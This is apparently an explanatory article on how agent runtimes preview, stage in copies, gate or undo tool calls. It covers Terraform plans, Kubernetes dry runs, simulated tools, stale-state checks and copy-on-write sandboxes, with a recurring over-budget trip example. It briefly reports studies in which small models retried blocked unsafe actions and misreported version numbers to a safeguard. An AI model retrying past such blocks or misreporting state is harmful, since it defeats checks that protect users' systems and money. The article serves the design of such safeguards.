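# Agent runtimes that preview, stage or undo tool calls before their effects become external

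## What it means to make a tool call provisional

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions, commands and web services that read or change something outside the model. The model only produces text. The runtime, a layer of ordinary software between the model and its tools, receives each proposed call and determines what happens to it. Most runtimes carry out the call, so the file is changed or the message is sent, and someone has to deal with any mistake afterwards.

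A tool call is provisional when the runtime, or a person using it, can still drop, reverse or offset its effect while the rest of the task is unfinished. Some runtimes show a plan before anything runs. Others run the call in a copy of the environment, delay it, or run it for real and keep a way to reverse it. Most of these methods come from database research and are decades older than language models. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue that the new difficulty lies at the boundary between agent and tool, because the tools often belong to other companies and the shared interfaces carry little information about which effects can be delayed and which can be undone.

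### The agent loop

GitHub's *Agent loop*, a documentation page for its command-line agent, describes the basic cycle. The program sends the conversation so far to the model, which replies, possibly with requests for tools. The program runs those tools, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. Anthropic documents the same cycle for its agent kit, where it ends when the model replies without a tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

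By the time a tool returns its result, the effect is usually final, because the tool is often a thin wrapper around an operation that its provider treats as complete in itself. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Atomix* that common orchestration software treats an effect as settled once the tool returns. Effects can become final this early even when the underlying system supports undo. Databases, for example, let a program roll back changes made in an open transaction. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that writes to an SQLite database and found that it committed each update before returning, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to act on.

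A runtime can return the conversation and the agent's working memory to an earlier checkpoint, but a flight the agent has booked stays in the airline's system. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, has a separate grade for such effects called "agent-reversible", which means that the runtime can restore the agent's own state, but the effects may already have reached outside systems.

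A tool call's return is only a message about the call's effect, and Trofimov and Novikov distinguish the two. When an agent buys a flight, the booking either exists in the airline's system or does not, while the runtime's observation of the call can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". If the connection breaks after the airline has issued the ticket but before the reply arrives, the purchase is final, but the runtime cannot determine whether it happened.

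### Effects, undo and compensation

An effect is a change that a tool call makes to anything outside the model's context, which is the text the model is working from. An effect is external if others can observe it or if the runtime cannot restore the earlier state on its own. Editing a note in a private folder is an effect, but it isn't external if the runtime kept the old version and can restore it. Sending an email or booking a hotel is an external effect. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, makes a similar distinction. It offers full rollback only for recoverable local state. It delays external effects until the work has passed its checks, and after releasing them it can only compensate for them or audit them.

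The terms "commit" and "abort" come from databases. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) defined a transaction as a group of actions that either commits, so that all its actions persist, or aborts, so that none of its effects survive. Agent runtimes use the terms more loosely. Commit means that provisional effects become final, and abort means that the runtime drops or reverses them as far as it can. Gray noted that some actions, which he called "real", cannot be undone, and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. The system must defer such actions until commit. *Understanding Soft Errors in Uncore Components* (2015), a study of hardware faults, gives the corresponding rule for systems that recover from checkpoints, which is that they must release output only when they are certain not to roll back to a state before that output.

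Undo restores the earlier state exactly. If an agent overwrites a private file and the runtime saved the old version, the runtime writes the old version back. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for this:

- a version history or a saved copy holds the prior state in full;
- the person or agent concerned already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

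An audit log, for instance, may record the old state, but it doesn't give anyone permission to restore that state, and it can't retract what outsiders have already seen.

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a further payment of the difference. The wrong payment stays in the books, and the employee was short of money in the meantime.

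Undo and compensation can be hard to tell apart. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent tool create a database table and then dropped the table. This restored the state they measured for an ordinary table, but when the table had automatically numbered rows, an empty internal counter table stayed behind. The leftover is probably harmless, but someone has to decide whether it is acceptable, which exact undo does not require.

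### A trip over budget

An example adapted from Trofimov and Novikov recurs throughout. An agent has 1,500 euros to arrange a trip. To save time, it makes two bookings in parallel, a non-refundable flight for 900 euros and a hotel with free cancellation for 700 euros. It then has to email the travellers a confirmation.

Both bookings succeed and are correctly reported as successful, but together they cost 1,600 euros, 100 more than the budget. If the agent now aborts, it can cancel the hotel and recover 700 euros, but the flight stays booked and 900 euros are lost on a trip that nobody will take. The flight booking is then residue, an effect that remains after the work it belonged to is aborted. If the email has already been sent, the travellers also have a confirmation for a cancelled room. The agent could instead keep the flight and look for a room at 600 euros or less, but that is a new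 plan, and such a room may not exist.

No tool failed in this example, so the runtime has no error to react to, and a retry would only make things worse. The violated condition is the budget for the whole task, which neither the airline nor the hotel has access to.

### Effect classes

How much a runtime can do about the trip depends on the effect class of each call, a label that describes whether its effect can wait and whether it has a way back. Mohammadi and colleagues sort effects by these two properties. In their runtime the label comes from an adapter, a wrapper around the tool that declares what the tool touches and how to hold or reverse its effect. They define three classes (reversible, bufferable, and irreversible and gated) and an optional fourth. The reversible class has a variant for effects that cost something to reverse, which gets its own row below:

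| Effect class | When the agent makes the call | At commit | At abort | In the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The tool runs at once | The runtime accepts the effect as final | The runtime compensates | Hotel with free cancellation |
| Reversible with cost (variant of reversible) | The tool runs at once | The runtime accepts the effect as final | The runtime compensates, and a fee or other loss remains | The same hotel, if it charged a cancellation fee |
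| Bufferable | The runtime stores the change and returns a provisional acknowledgment | The runtime applies the change | The runtime discards it | An itinerary file on the agent's own disk |
| Irreversible and gated | The adapter holds the call and reports it as queued | The tool runs for the first time | The runtime drops the call | Non-refundable flight; confirmation email |
| Idempotent with known outcome (optional) | The tool runs at once, with a key that lets the provider recognise repeats | The runtime accepts the effect as final | Same path as "reversible", but with no custom compensation | A card charge through a payment service that accepts such keys |

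"Reversible" is used loosely here to cover both a file edit, which a saved copy can undo exactly, and the hotel booking, which the hotel has seen and may have acted on by turning another guest away. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, cancelling the booking is a compensation, even though it is free.

The flight purchase should be gated, like the email, because no later call can bring back the 900 euros. But with gating, the agent receives a notice that the purchase is queued instead of the ticket number it might expect, and the fare can rise or the seats can sell out while the call waits. The classes also don't include the budget, so Atomix relies on a function the developer supplies to compare 1,600 with 1,500 before the runtime releases the purchase.

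Gray sorted actions in a similar way 45 years earlier, also using a travel agent as an example. He separated actions that need no undoing, such as writes to temporary files, from actions that the system can undo or redo and from real actions, which it can only defer. Airline and hotel bookings formed a further group. Each is a finished transaction for the other company, so the travel agent can reverse it only by running another one. Gray expected most transactions to have a ready-made counterpart that reverses them. For those without one, he suggested that the system send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". An agent that needs to cancel a non-refundable fare is in roughly the same position today.

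### Why the class depends on the provider's terms

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate Atomix with a trip in which the flight is a refundable hold and the hotel charges a cancellation fee. In the example used here, the 900-euro flight is non-refundable and the hotel is free to cancel. The same model could book both trips through tools with the same names, because the cancellation terms depend on the contracts with the airline and the hotel, not on the model's confidence that a booking is refundable. The Atomix adapter therefore determines the class of a call from its arguments, so one booking tool can produce a reversible call for a flexible fare and a gated call for a non-refundable one.

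The terms can also expire. Free cancellation normally ends at a deadline, and after it the hotel resembles the flight. *POLAR* (2026), a system that scores proposed actions by how well later ones could reverse them, has a separate rule for this. Each known way back carries a weight *w*, and the score φ of a single step depends on the kind of way back:

- for a true inverse, φ = *w*;
- for a compensation with some loss, φ = *w* × (1 − *w*_loss), so that a weight of 1 and a loss weight of 0.2 give 0.8;
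- for reversibility under a condition, φ = *w* while the condition holds and 0 once it does not;
- for an action that irreversibly uses something up, or has an external side effect, φ = 0.

On the day after the deadline the hotel's score falls from *w* to zero, although neither the tool nor the call has changed.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the user's circumstances, so closing a browser tab, for example, doesn't fit in a single class. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to recover the text by reopening it. Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost drafts typed in a rich-text editor.

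Judgments about how far a tool's effects can be undone are unsettled. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers and judged that 333 had no effect on outside state. They labelled the other 203 as restorable (31), compensable (18), hard to recover (39) or irreversible (115). These are draft labels. When one of the two reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was over whether outside observation counts and who can carry out the recovery. The figures are weak evidence about tools in general, but they give little reason to expect exact undo for most calls that change something. To keep labels cautious, *L3M* computes each tool's grade from the kinds of effect the tool can have. A tool can be declared harder to undo than its computed grade, but the system will not start if one is declared easier.

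### Three moments at which a runtime can step in

*Before the call*, a runtime can preview it. Anthropic's agent kit, for example, already lets developers attach hooks that intercept, change or block a call before it runs. For the trip, the runtime would ask both providers for prices, add the quoted 900 and 700, and stop before booking anything. This requires the tool to offer a quote or a dry run, a call that reports what would happen without doing it. Some tasks can't be previewed this way. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer.

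*During the call*, the runtime can keep the effect from becoming external. It can run the call on a copy of the environment, which works for files and databases but not for an airline's reservation system. It can also hold the call, as with the gated flight and email. The tool must act on state that the runtime can copy, tolerate delay, or offer a provisional version of its effect, such as a reservation that expires on its own. If an airline held the seat for a day, the agent could arrange the hotel before committing to the flight.

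*After the call*, the runtime can undo or compensate. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) favours checking at this point if the call can be undone or its possible damage is limited, because people often judge a finished result more easily than a proposed action. To undo a call, the runtime needs a saved earlier state and permission to write it back. To compensate, it needs a cancel or refund operation and reliable knowledge that the original call took effect. The hotel meets these requirements, but the flight does not.

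A runtime can combine all three on one trip, with quotes for both bookings, an immediate booking for the hotel, and a gate for the flight and the email. To do so, it has to know what each tool supports, but tools declare very little of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and tools, defines four optional yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. None of them covers quotes, holds or refunds. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the declarations of 98,291 MCP tools and found that only 12.9 per cent carried the "destructive" hint where it applies, which is on tools that do more than read. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes, no combination produced "compensable", and every tool that changes something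 in the outside world was classed as irreversible. Under that translation, the hotel with free cancellation and the non-refundable flight fall into the same class. Current runtimes fill the gap with their own adapters and similar declarations, which developers write for each tool.

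## Previewing calls and approving a plan before it runs

A preview describes what a tool call would do before it runs, so that someone can still decline it. The tool's provider can produce one by processing the request and stopping before the change is made, or by quoting a price. The runtime can produce one by comparing the state the user wants with the state it has on record. If neither the provider nor the runtime can do this, another language model can simulate the tool and predict its reply. Cloud engineers have used commands that produce the first two kinds of preview for years, and some agents that manage cloud systems now use the same ones.

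### Plan-then-apply in Terraform

Engineers use HashiCorp's Terraform to set up cloud machines, networks and storage. Terraform first lists the changes it would make and carries them out only after approval, a workflow called plan-then-apply. In *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three descriptions of the infrastructure. Configuration files describe what the engineers want. A state file records the resources Terraform manages and their attributes. The remote state is what the cloud reports, one resource at a time, because the cloud keeps no central list.

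HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out how these become a plan:

1. Terraform reads the current state of the existing remote objects and updates its own record.
2. It compares the configuration with that record and notes the differences.
3. It proposes actions that would make the remote objects match the configuration.
4. The engineer can save the proposal to a file and share it for review.
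5. After approval, the engineer passes the file to the apply command, which carries it out.

Without a saved plan file, Terraform's apply command computes a new plan and asks for approval. With a saved file, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it, as HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains. This is useful for agents because a model that describes its intentions in prose can still issue different calls afterwards. The file needs protection because it contains passwords and other sensitive values in readable form.

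A plan covers only what Terraform manages, so it leaves out a subnet that a colleague created by hand in the cloud provider's web console. Engineers can switch off the first step to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. Some values don't exist yet when Terraform writes the plan. For a new machine's network address, the plan has only the placeholder "(known after apply)", as phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* shows.

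An accurate plan can also include an unwanted change. Suppose an engineer enlarges a server by hand during an emergency and doesn't update the configuration. Terraform plans changes to make the infrastructure match the configuration, so the next plan will include shrinking the server again. To a reviewer who doesn't know about the emergency, this will look like a routine size change.

Yang and colleagues built an agent, NSync, to repair such mismatches by updating the configuration. It can't test its changes on live infrastructure, so it uses Terraform's plan as one of several read-only checks. Across 372 test scenarios, it succeeded on the first attempt 80 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. NSync also had logs of the manual changes and a memory of earlier repairs, so previews explain at most part of the difference.

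*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that writes Terraform configurations and puts each one through a syntax check, a policy check, a price estimate and a trial deployment. With GPT-5, the full system scored 74.02 on a benchmark of cloud set-up tasks, and the score fell to 56.93 without feedback from the trial deployment. That feedback came from both computing the plan and applying it in a sandbox, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the plan alone.

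### Dry runs by the provider

Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across many machines, lets a client mark a request as a dry run, which the server treats almost like a real request. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the object, passes it through admission controllers (plug-ins that can reject or alter a request) and returns the finished object without storing it. It also checks for merge conflicts with other changes.

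Some admission controllers have side effects of their own, which complicates dry runs. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design proposal for the feature, gives the example of the quota controller, which reduces the available quota when a request arrives. If it treated a dry run as a real request, the preview would use up quota. The server therefore accepts a dry run only if every admission controller involved has declared that it has no side effects in that mode.

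A Kubernetes dry run can succeed even if the requested service would fail to run, for example because its container image can't be downloaded or because it crashes on starting. Kubernetes normally stores an object first, and separate programs then do the work the object describes. According to the documentation for Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, these programs do nothing during a dry run, no containers start, and the server contacts no external systems.

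A dry run can also fail when a plan creates several objects, even if the real sequence would work. Kubernetes handles one object per create or update request and has no way to submit a group as a transaction. Since a dry run stores nothing, a dry run of the second object takes place in a cluster where the first one doesn't exist. One experimental option, for forcibly deleting corrupted objects, doesn't allow dry runs at all, even though such a deletion can break the whole cluster.

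Patil and colleagues also cite dry runs at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which test whether a call would succeed without changing anything. Knowing that a call would succeed doesn't tell the user what the result would look like. In 2024 they proposed that services go further for agents and return a preview of the uncommitted result, which the user could approve before it became final. For example, an airline could return the itinerary, full price and cancellation terms, and issue the ticket only after the traveller agreed.

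They generally prefer to check results afterwards, but not always. They write that it is better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that for an audit report it might be better to check the process. A non-refundable flight is a stronger case for checking first, because discarding a bad booking means losing the fare.

### Simulated replies from a language model

Many tools offer no dry run, and the runtime can't read the state behind them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, let an agent practise on simulated tools instead. Gecko builds each simulated tool from a description of the real one, which a language model first converts into a standard format if necessary. A planning model then proposes calls, and Gecko responds in four steps:

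1. **It validates the call.** Fixed rules check that the tool exists, that the required arguments are present and that they have the right type. A helper model looks for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a stock-price tool expects the ticker AAPL.
2. **It writes a reply.** A helper model produces a response in the real tool's format that fits what has happened so far.
3. **It updates a record of the task.** If the record says there are three apples in the cart and the reply says that one was removed, the record now says two.
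4. **It judges the attempt.** When the planning model has finished, a judge model draws up a checklist from the user's request and compares it with the calls, the replies and the record.

The refinement method, GATS, repeats this process. In one example, the user wants a folder called "temp" inside "document", but the first attempt creates it next to "document". The judge reports the unmet item, and the planning model tries again in a new session that starts from the same state. Once an attempt passes, GATS puts the successful plan before the user's request, and the agent carries out the task with the real tools.

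Zhang and colleagues tested GATS on two benchmarks. BFCLv3 measures whether models choose the right tools and arguments, and τ²-bench measures whether agents complete customer-service tasks for a simulated shop and airline. The table gives the overall scores for three of the models, in per cent:

| Model | BFCLv3 alone | BFCLv3 with GATS | τ²-bench alone | τ²-bench with GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
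| GPT-4o | 76.93 | 84.62 | 54.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 79.97 | 85.19 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.63 | 81.11 | 85.5 | 87.9 |

The gains are consistent, though on τ²-bench they are smaller for the models that already did well. They also require more computation. On the airline tasks, GATS raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 57 to 65 per cent, while token use roughly tripled, from about 80,000 to 238,000 per task. Real tool calls rose only from 6.7 to 7.8.

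Most of the benefit of GATS seems to come from its judge. On multi-turn BFCLv3 tasks, GPT-4o scored 61 per cent alone and 72 per cent with GATS. Replacing the judge with a rule that accepted any attempt containing a tool call lowered the score to 61.5 per cent. Removing the argument checks lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

A simulated reply can mislead the agent. In one test, the validator caught every syntactic error but only 63 to 71 per cent of semantic errors, depending on the helper model. The judge, working from simulated replies, accepted 12.5 per cent of the solutions that had failed. It did no better with replies from real tools, so the simulation did not cause this weakness. However, the judge recognised only 91.3 per cent of correct solutions with simulated replies, compared with 96.7 per cent with real ones.

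Simulation is harder when the result depends on facts the model can't know, such as which seats an airline has left. Zhang and colleagues name airline reservations as a case where simulated and real results may differ, so for τ²-bench they ran read-only tools for real and used Gecko to simulate the tools that change something. In their tests, the same model did the planning, wrote the replies and judged the result. If it wrongly believes that a fare is refundable, it could repeat the mistake in all three roles.

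Gecko also has no equivalent of Terraform's saved plan. GATS makes good calls more likely but doesn't stop bad ones, because the plan that succeeded in simulation is only advice, and the agent can depart from it once it has the real tools. If every simulated attempt fails, the agent goes ahead without advice.

### Changes between approval and apply

An approved plan can go out of date before the runtime applies it. Suppose an agent finds three unused storage volumes, A, B and C, and an engineer approves a plan to delete them. A colleague then attaches B to a machine, and an accounting program adds a label to C. The runtime should still delete A and C but keep B.

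One safeguard is to check version numbers, which many systems increase each time a record changes. The runtime can note each volume's number when it makes the plan and have the system refuse the deletion if the number has changed since. This protects B, but it also blocks the deletion of C, where only a label changed. The runtime can instead check that no machine is using the volume, which is the condition that made the deletion safe. This check allows the deletion of A and C but still protects B.

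Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the difference with a test system called ShiftGuard. They took sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and changed the data between the agent's reading of it and its action. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. Each safeguard then faced the same proposed actions on a PostgreSQL database. The strictest one, the global check, refused to act if anything in the system had changed:

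| Safeguard | Unsafe actions, as share of all attempts | Share of harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, as share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The researchers tested each safeguard on 3,520 attempts, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change. The condition check couldn't reach 100 per cent completion, because blocking was the right response in many attempts. The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the table doesn't show how often a real system would block or fail.

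For all of these checks, the database has to test the version or condition as part of the write itself. When the runtime checked first and wrote in a separate step, and the researchers placed a change exactly between the two, the result was as bad as having no check. With randomly timed changes, the separate check let through at most 0.2 per cent unsafe actions. Checking just before the write is therefore worthwhile where nothing better is available, as with most outside services, but a change can still occur in the short time between the two steps.

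The condition check depends on someone listing the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their list left out, and the check missed all five. The version check caught three of them because they changed the record in question, but it missed the other two, which were changes to other tables.

One of these two closely resembles the storage volumes. An agent deletes an item that nothing refers to, while another program records a new reference to it in a separate table. Similarly, attaching volume B might change only the machine's record and not B's version. The researchers made the delete command check for references, which caught those already in place. But when the two operations overlapped, the unsafe deletion went through in all 100 trials. It stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock on the item before proceeding. The lock added little delay, raising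 the typical time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, but it requires the other program's cooperation, which an agent's runtime usually can't enforce.

Version checks can also fail if the runtime takes the version number from the model. In tests of this setup with three small models, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe actions. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had read. If it read version 17 but wrote 18, and a dangerous change then moved the record to 18, the check passed. When the runtime tracked the version number itself, no unsafe action got through.

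Agents often retry after a block. In cases where no retry was safe, models retried 48.2 per cent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 5.2 per cent when they were shown the current record and told that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6 per cent when the message named the failed condition. These models were also small, and larger ones may behave differently, but a specific message takes little effort to add.

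### Evidence, policy and authority

An agent's decision often depends on more than the record it is about to change. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the runtime checked permission with a separate service and then wrote to the database. When someone revoked the permission between the two steps, the write still went through, and 9.1 per cent of all attempts were unsafe.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose a stricter standard, "cognitive serializability". In databases, serializability means that overlapping transactions have the same result as if they had run one after another. He and Yu extend this to the information behind a decision. The data, evidence, policy and authority must all still be valid at a single moment and stay valid until the change is permanent.

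In He and Yu's example, an agent orders supplies. It reads the stock level, looks up the vendor's certificate, applies a spending policy and checks for a manager's approval. While the agent is working, the issuer may revoke the certificate. The certificate file hasn't changed, so a check of its contents still succeeds. He and Yu therefore have the runtime record what the certificate contained and, separately, that it was the valid one at the time.

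The strict version of the proposal allows an action only if nothing the model saw has changed, which amounts to a version check on all its inputs. The weaker version allows changes if a fixed rule accepts the action against all the current values together. Suppose the agent has found a 560-euro room, which brings the trip to 1,460 euros, and the budget is 1,500. The trip would still be within budget if the fare rose by 30 euros, or if the budget were cut to 1,470. If both happen, the trip costs 1,490 euros and is over budget, but checking each change against the old value of the other would miss this.

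The hard part is keeping outside information valid until the commit. The runtime can do this if the information sits in the same database, if its issuer reserves it or takes part in the commit, or if the issuer guarantees it for a fixed period. A fare hold is roughly a reservation of this kind. For a guaranteed period from ℓ⁻ to ℓ⁺, He and Yu require

ℓ⁻ + 2ε ≤ *t* and *t* + *b* + 2ε ≤ ℓ⁺,

where *t* is the moment of the final check, *b* the longest time the commit can take afterwards, and ε the largest clock error. If a fare is guaranteed until noon, the clocks are accurate to one second and the purchase takes at most 30 seconds, the final check must happen by 11:59:28. An ordinary timeout isn't enough to establish *b*, because it doesn't prove that the purchase will be final by then. An expiry time printed on a quote doesn't amount to a guarantee either.

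He and Yu report that their prototype prevented every problem they introduced in 28 test histories and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. The tests show that the prototype follows its rules. The guarantee depends on the runtime recording everything the agent reads, and it doesn't cover what the model learned in training. It also requires outside services to keep information from changing. If an airline can't do this, the runtime has to reject the purchase or accept a weaker guarantee.

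### Previewing the trip

In the original trip, price quotes alone reveal the overspend before the runtime buys anything, so the agent can look for a cheaper room while it still has its full budget.

A dry run of each booking wouldn't be enough, because each is valid on its own. The runtime also has to combine the results. Khan and colleagues' system does something similar for cloud costs. It adds max(0, cost − budget), multiplied by a weight, to a score that decides which fault its agents repair first. For the trip, the unweighted penalty is 100. The system takes prices from a stored catalogue, which would be risky for air fares. A simulated airline would be worse, because a model could generate a false fare of 750 euros that makes the trip appear to fit the budget.

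The confirmation email is harder to preview, because it should contain a ticket number that doesn't exist until the airline issues the ticket. The runtime can leave a blank for the number in the plan, as Terraform does for a new network address. The user then approves the recipients, the wording and the rule that the blank will hold the number the airline returns. This works because the missing value doesn't affect which steps come next.

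Later steps often depend on results the agent doesn't have yet. If the agent first has to ask the travellers which part of town they prefer, it can't name the hotel in advance, and a complete plan would have to cover every possible answer. A practical alternative is to plan in stages, where the runtime previews the steps up to the next unknown result, applies them, and plans again with the actual answer. Gecko does this in multi-turn conversations, running the real tools at the end of each turn and using their results to correct the simulated record. However, each stage may need its own approval, and the early stages can include calls that can't be undone. A user who approves the flight before the agent has found a hotel accepts a risk that the plan doesn't describe.

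### Whether people can judge long plans

Approval only helps if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan. Patil and colleagues argue for checking afterwards because code is hard to read, but they didn't test reviewers. Long plans plausibly have the same problem. A reviewer can easily look up three volumes one by one, but with 300 deletions will probably check a few and trust the rest.

HashiCorp recommends splitting very large configurations into smaller ones that engineers can apply independently, which also gives reviewers shorter plans. Software can take over the checks that follow a fixed rule. Khan and colleagues describe policy tools that examine every proposed change and block, for instance, any publicly readable storage area. These tools check long plans as thoroughly as short ones, but they only catch problems that someone has written a rule for.

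For the trip, the runtime can check the total against the budget every time and show the user only the choices that need judgement. For example, a 590-euro room an hour from the meeting would be within budget, but the traveller may not want it.

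## Running calls in a copy of the environment

Dry runs and simulated replies only predict what a tool call would do. To get the actual result, the runtime can run the call on a copy of the files, programs or database the agent is working on, a method called shadow execution. If the result is good, the runtime promotes the copy, meaning it applies the copy's changes to the original. Otherwise it discards the copy. Shadow execution works for most of what a coding agent does on its own machine, but not for what it does in other companies' systems.

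### How copy-on-write works

Copying a whole project folder for every attempt would be slow, and most of the copied files would never change. Copy-on-write avoids this by copying a file only when a program first changes it:

1. The original folder serves as a read-only base.
2. The runtime places an empty private layer on top, which receives all writes. When a program first changes a file from the base, the file system copies that file into the private layer and changes the copy.
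3. When a program reads a file, the file system looks in the private layer first and then in the base. If a program has deleted a file, the layer holds a marker that stops the base version from reappearing.
4. At the end, the runtime either applies the layer's changes and deletions to the original or throws the layer away.

Linux has a built-in version of this, the overlay file system. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a file in the upper layer hides a file of the same name in the lower layer, while directories of the same name appear as one.

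Suppose an agent has to connect a web service to a monitoring site. It edits a configuration file, installs a package in the project folder and posts a test message to the site. The private layer now holds the edited file, the package's files and at most a log entry about the message, which is on another company's server. If the runtime discards the layer, the edit and the installation are undone, but the monitoring site still has the message. Any log entry is lost too, so the agent may post the message again on its next attempt.

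Discarding the copied folder removes an installed package only if all the package's files are in that folder. In a demonstration of AgentFS, a tool from the database company Turso, a coding agent deletes a README file but the real file stays in place. The tool's start message labels the project folder as copy-on-write, but it lists several other folders as writable without that label, including one used by the package manager npm. Anything the agent writes to those folders would presumably remain after the user discards the session.

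### Branches of a file system

Agents often try several solutions in parallel and keep the one that passes the tests. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a "branch context" for this, which combines a private copy-on-write view of the files with a group of processes. Each branch starts from the same original state, runs separately, and then commits or aborts. Their file system, BranchFS, implements the file handling. The Linux system call that would manage the processes is only a proposal.

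When an agent tries three fixes for a bug, the runtime creates three branches and puts each fix in a separate private layer. By default, every branch is also reachable as a folder in the shared workspace, so the runtime has to restrict each agent's view to its own branch to keep the attempts apart. A branch can have branches of its own, which commit to their parent branch, not directly to the original.

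When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies that branch's deletions and changed files to the parent and invalidates the other branches, since they started from files that are now out of date. Aborting a branch discards it but leaves its siblings running. Committing only one branch avoids merging, but if two fixes pass the tests, the runtime keeps the one that finishes first even if the other is better. Wang and Zheng's Python library for BranchFS therefore also has a mode that waits for all candidates and commits the one with the highest score.

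Creating a branch takes little time, even for a large folder. On a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory, Wang and Zheng measured 292 microseconds for a folder of 100 files and 310 microseconds for one of 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes took about 0.3 milliseconds and committing 1 MB took 2.1, while aborting took 0.9 milliseconds or less. Reading was slower than on the ordinary file system, at 1,655 MB per second compared with 8,800, but rose to 7,236 when unmodified files could bypass the BranchFS program. These delays hardly matter when a model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to reply. However, the largest commit measured was 1 MB, and a large package can be hundreds of times that size. At the same rate, committing 500 MB would take about a second.

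Wang and Zheng state that an abort doesn't undo effects on the network or devices, or the effects of messages sent to other processes. BranchFS would restore the configuration file and remove the package, but it couldn't recall the message to the monitoring site. Wang and Zheng suggest holding such actions until commit, which requires a separate mechanism. Some file edits can also bypass the private layer. If the project contains a link to an absolute path outside the branch, an edit made through that link changes the original file.

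### Restoring files and processes together

Running programs also hold state in memory. Suppose the agent is using a Python session that has already read the new configuration and loaded the new package. If the runtime restores only the files, the session keeps using settings and code that are no longer on disk. If it restores only the session, the session's memory matches the old files, but the new ones are still on disk.

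Restoring files and restarting the programs is enough for some tasks. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs what a software project needs to run. A failed installation can leave package conflicts that a simple undo doesn't repair, and these may only show up several steps later. SetupX therefore saves a snapshot of its container, an isolated environment for programs, before it tries a fix from its store of past experience. It keeps the snapshots in a stack, so the agent can undo several bad steps at once. It takes them with Docker's commit command, which doesn't save the memory of running programs. That matters little for installing packages, but it is a problem when a program takes minutes to start or holds hours of work in memory.

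Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, restore files and processes as a pair. They found that little changes between an agent's steps. In a set of bug-fixing tasks, a step changed on average 12.2 per cent of the process memory and about 0.005 per cent of the file data. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes:

- **Files.** At a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current private layer and puts an empty one on top. To go back, it selects the layers that existed at the checkpoint and adds a new empty layer.
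- **Processes.** DeltaBox uses fork, a Linux operation that creates a second process sharing the first one's memory until either of them writes to it. It forks the agent's process and freezes the new one. To go back, it forks the frozen process again. In the background, it also saves a slower backup to disk in case it has to drop the frozen process to free memory.

DeltaBox takes checkpoints between actions, while the agent waits for the model's reply, so the saved files and memory are from the same moment. When it restores a checkpoint, it waits until the matching files are in place before giving the restored process a new command.

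To test this, Dong and colleagues replayed recorded searches on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects. In these searches the agent repeatedly returns to an earlier state and tries something else. The table gives the average time per operation:

| Method | Checkpoint (ms) | Restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat all earlier commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Save changes to a Firecracker virtual machine and its disk | 648 | 2,568 |
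| Save processes with CRIU, a Linux checkpoint tool, and files separately | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox, a virtual-machine sandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B, a virtual-machine sandbox | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

The 10.83 milliseconds don't delay the agent, because they fit into the wait for the model. When DeltaBox had to restore from the backup on disk, it took 9.29 milliseconds. Over whole searches, DeltaBox added 1 to 2 per cent to the model and tool time, compared with 64 to 86 per cent for E2B and 74 to 104 per cent for CubeSandbox.

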